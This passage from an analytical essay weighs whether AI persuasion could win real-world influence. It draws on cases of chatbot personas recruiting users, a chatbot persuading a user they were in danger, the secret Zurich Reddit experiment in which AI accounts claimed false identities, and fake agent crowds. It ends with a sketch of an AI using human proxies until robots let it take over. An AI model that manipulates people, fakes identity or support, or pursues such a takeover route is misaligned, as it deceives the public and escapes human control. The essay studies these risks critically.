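Some people go further and promote a particular AI character. For *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, a September 2025 post, Adele Lopez looked through hundreds, perhaps thousands, of Reddit accounts. From around April 2025, many users reported that their chatbot, usually GPT-4o, had "awakened" as a conscious being. They introduced it to others, posted what it wrote and gradually let it write nearly all their comments. Many set up forums or websites, campaigned for AI rights or shared prompts meant to bring out similar characters in other people's chats. Some wrote texts for future models to learn from.

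This is much closer to the scenario in the LessWrong post. The users gave the personas their accounts and much of their time, and Lopez thinks the AI often started the projects. But the users had little standing for the personas to use. Moderators of ordinary forums quickly shut down their posts, so they moved to their own forums, where they mostly talked to people and personas who already agreed. Lopez also found plans for replacing human civilisation, and calls them very silly.

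Lopez set out to find such cases, so the post can't show how common they are. Heavy drug use, mental illness and an interest in mysticism seemed to make people more susceptible, though successful software developers were affected too. Most writing about these personas has only described them, according to *Persona Parasitology*, a later post about what the comparison with parasites would predict.

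*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) contains more extreme examples. One user told a chatbot they would stop paying "the corporation that keeps you enslaved in here". Another came to believe that OpenAI was committing genocide and that they had to kill its employees. A third showed articles and accounts from people they knew to the chatbot as evidence that it wasn't conscious. The chatbot dismissed the evidence and persuaded the user that they were in danger because of what they had discovered.

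So a few people respond drastically, and advice from friends doesn't always protect them. But their responses would have done little to help an AI carry out a plan. Someone who cancels a subscription may lose access to the chatbot they want to free, and someone who threatens murder attracts the police.

A commenter on the LessWrong post imagines a likeable AI winning over a few talented people, such as engineers and security experts, who then help it win a politician's favor. But the commenter also has the impression that such people rarely become attached to an AI. If this is right, the people who are easiest to recruit may be poorly placed to help. Nobody has shown that the methods that work on them would also work on a politician.

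### False identities on Reddit

An AI can also claim standing it doesn't have. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost four million members. People post opinions there for others to argue against, and award a "delta" to anyone who changes their view. For each post, AI models drafted 16 replies, another model picked the best in a knockout tournament, and the account published it after a delay of around 15 minutes.

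*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the team's summary, reports that 17% of the AI's replies earned a delta when it saw only the post, and 18% when it also had a guess at the poster's age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics. The rate was 9% for a version trained to imitate the forum's style and about 3% for comments from ordinary members.

The comparison with ordinary members is weak because the team randomly assigned posts among the three AI versions, while members chose when and where to comment. The researchers also discarded every post that its author later deleted, which left 478 of 1,061. If none of the discarded posts would have earned a delta and the deletions were spread evenly, the two better versions would have succeeded about 8% of the time, still well above the members' 3%. But a delta can mark a very small change of mind, and the people who gave them had asked for counterarguments.

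Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, later analysed 1,532 comments that Reddit allowed the moderators to release. In 43% of them, the AI claimed an identity, such as belonging to a profession or having survived a trauma. About 65% appealed to personal experience but only 4% to formal credentials. Readers can often look up a credential, but they can almost never check a stranger's past. The experiment can't show whether the false identities helped, because none of its three conditions isolated them and the released comments aren't labelled with the version of the AI that wrote them.

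The experiment gives a rough figure for *q* where nobody is checking. The team reported that no member had suggested the comments came from an AI. If that held for all 1,061 posts, the true chance of a reader raising the suspicion was probably below about 0.3% per reply. With a success rate of 17%, the AI would almost always succeed before readers exposed it. But success here meant winning a point in an online argument, where nobody had much reason to ask who was writing.

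The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told the members on 26 April. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", and Reddit banned all the accounts. The researchers' paper disappeared from public view, and the principal investigator received a formal warning. In four months the accounts had collected more than 10,000 points of "karma", Reddit's measure of reputation, but after the ban they could no longer use it to persuade anyone. Some of the people they had already persuaded may have kept their new opinions.

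### Crowds that aren't there

Having many supporters is another kind of standing. A proposal that appears to have ten thousand supporters gets a hearing that a lone stranger's proposal wouldn't, and one operator with many AI accounts could fake that support.

Some of the best evidence on such crowds comes from a social network for AI agents, where researchers can check the posting records. *Mind Viruses* (2026) studied a message that asked agents to post in a certain forum and pass the request on. Seven accounts, all posting at the same rate, wrote most of the forum's posts, which made it look as if the idea were spreading from agent to agent. When those accounts stopped, the forum soon went quiet. At most, the message persuaded agents who saw it directly, and they didn't pass it on.

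*The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) traced several famous episodes on a network of AI agents back to their earliest posts. Commentators had taken the agents' talk of AI consciousness as a sign that they were becoming self-aware, but the study found signs that people had written some of the early material. Another popular theme used a phrase from the network's own instructions, and it declined sharply when a restart interrupted the automatic suggestions. The study shows how an investigator can expose a fake crowd by checking who posted first, when they posted and what happened after they stopped. Because these crowds were made up of machines, it doesn't show how many people would believe in a fake one.

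### Why a check is so damaging

Real standing survives checking because other people confirm it. A hospital will say that a doctor works there, and a professional register will list her licence. Someone faking their standing is exposed if even one check works. If each check has an independent 30% chance of catching a fraud, five checks will catch it 83% of the time.

An operator who loses one fake account may also lose all the others, because an investigator who recognises one by its timing can look for others with the same pattern. A real community can disown a member who lies and continue without them.

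Borrowed standing holds up to scrutiny much better than fake standing. Anyone who checks whether a minister holds her office will find that she does. To detect the AI's influence, they would have to find out why she supports the proposal, which is harder, and she may sincerely believe that she thought of it herself. For an AI seeking lasting influence, one real official is therefore more useful than many invented supporters. Fake standing is more useful when the AI needs a quick decision and the later consequences don't matter to its goal. Many human fraudsters have used it this way.

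### When rivals have the same tools

The cases so far assume that only one side has a superhuman persuader. A politician whose opponent became far more convincing would try to get the same help. One commenter on the LessWrong post calls the pursuit of power over others a zero-sum game and expects more people to join in if AI makes persuasion easy. Power might then spread more evenly.

If two equally good persuaders argue opposite sides to the same minister, their efforts should roughly cancel out. Her decision would then depend on other things, such as which side she already trusts, whom she owes a favour and who can get an appointment. Equal access to persuasive AI might therefore make social capital more important. If anyone can produce an excellent case for anything, an excellent case is also weaker evidence of who is right, so a sensible listener will pay more attention to who is making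 it.

But rivals may not have equal access. Hackenburg and colleagues expect that the best systems could go to those who already have the most resources, such as large companies, political campaigns and governments. They also suggest that cheap persuasion could help small charities and activists compete with richer opponents. Even if every side had the same system, its supplier could gain influence by deciding which positions the model will argue for. For example, it could refuse to let the model make one campaign's case.

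Such a supplier already has money, customers and a legal identity. The history of GPT-4o shows how much control these assets give a supplier over even a well-loved model. An AI that wanted influence of its own would have to persuade its supplier, hide from it or escape from it. If it escaped, it could no longer use the supplier's standing.

### Who still needs the social capital

An AI can borrow social capital instead of building its own, but somebody must still have accumulated it. A minister who acts for an AI lets it use a network that she may have spent twenty years building. The AI then depends on a person it can't fully control. She can withdraw her help, and she may also lose an election or develop aims of her own. The AI would then have to find someone else.

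That risk matters less if the AI needs her only once. Another commenter on the LessWrong post asks what an AI that couldn't run civilisation without people would do with power. Someone suggests in reply that it would convince everyone it was safe, speed up the building of robots that could do people's work, and then take over. It would need its proxies' standing only until the robots were ready. Until then it would depend on everyone who had to approve, pay for and build the robots, and any of those people might start asking questions.
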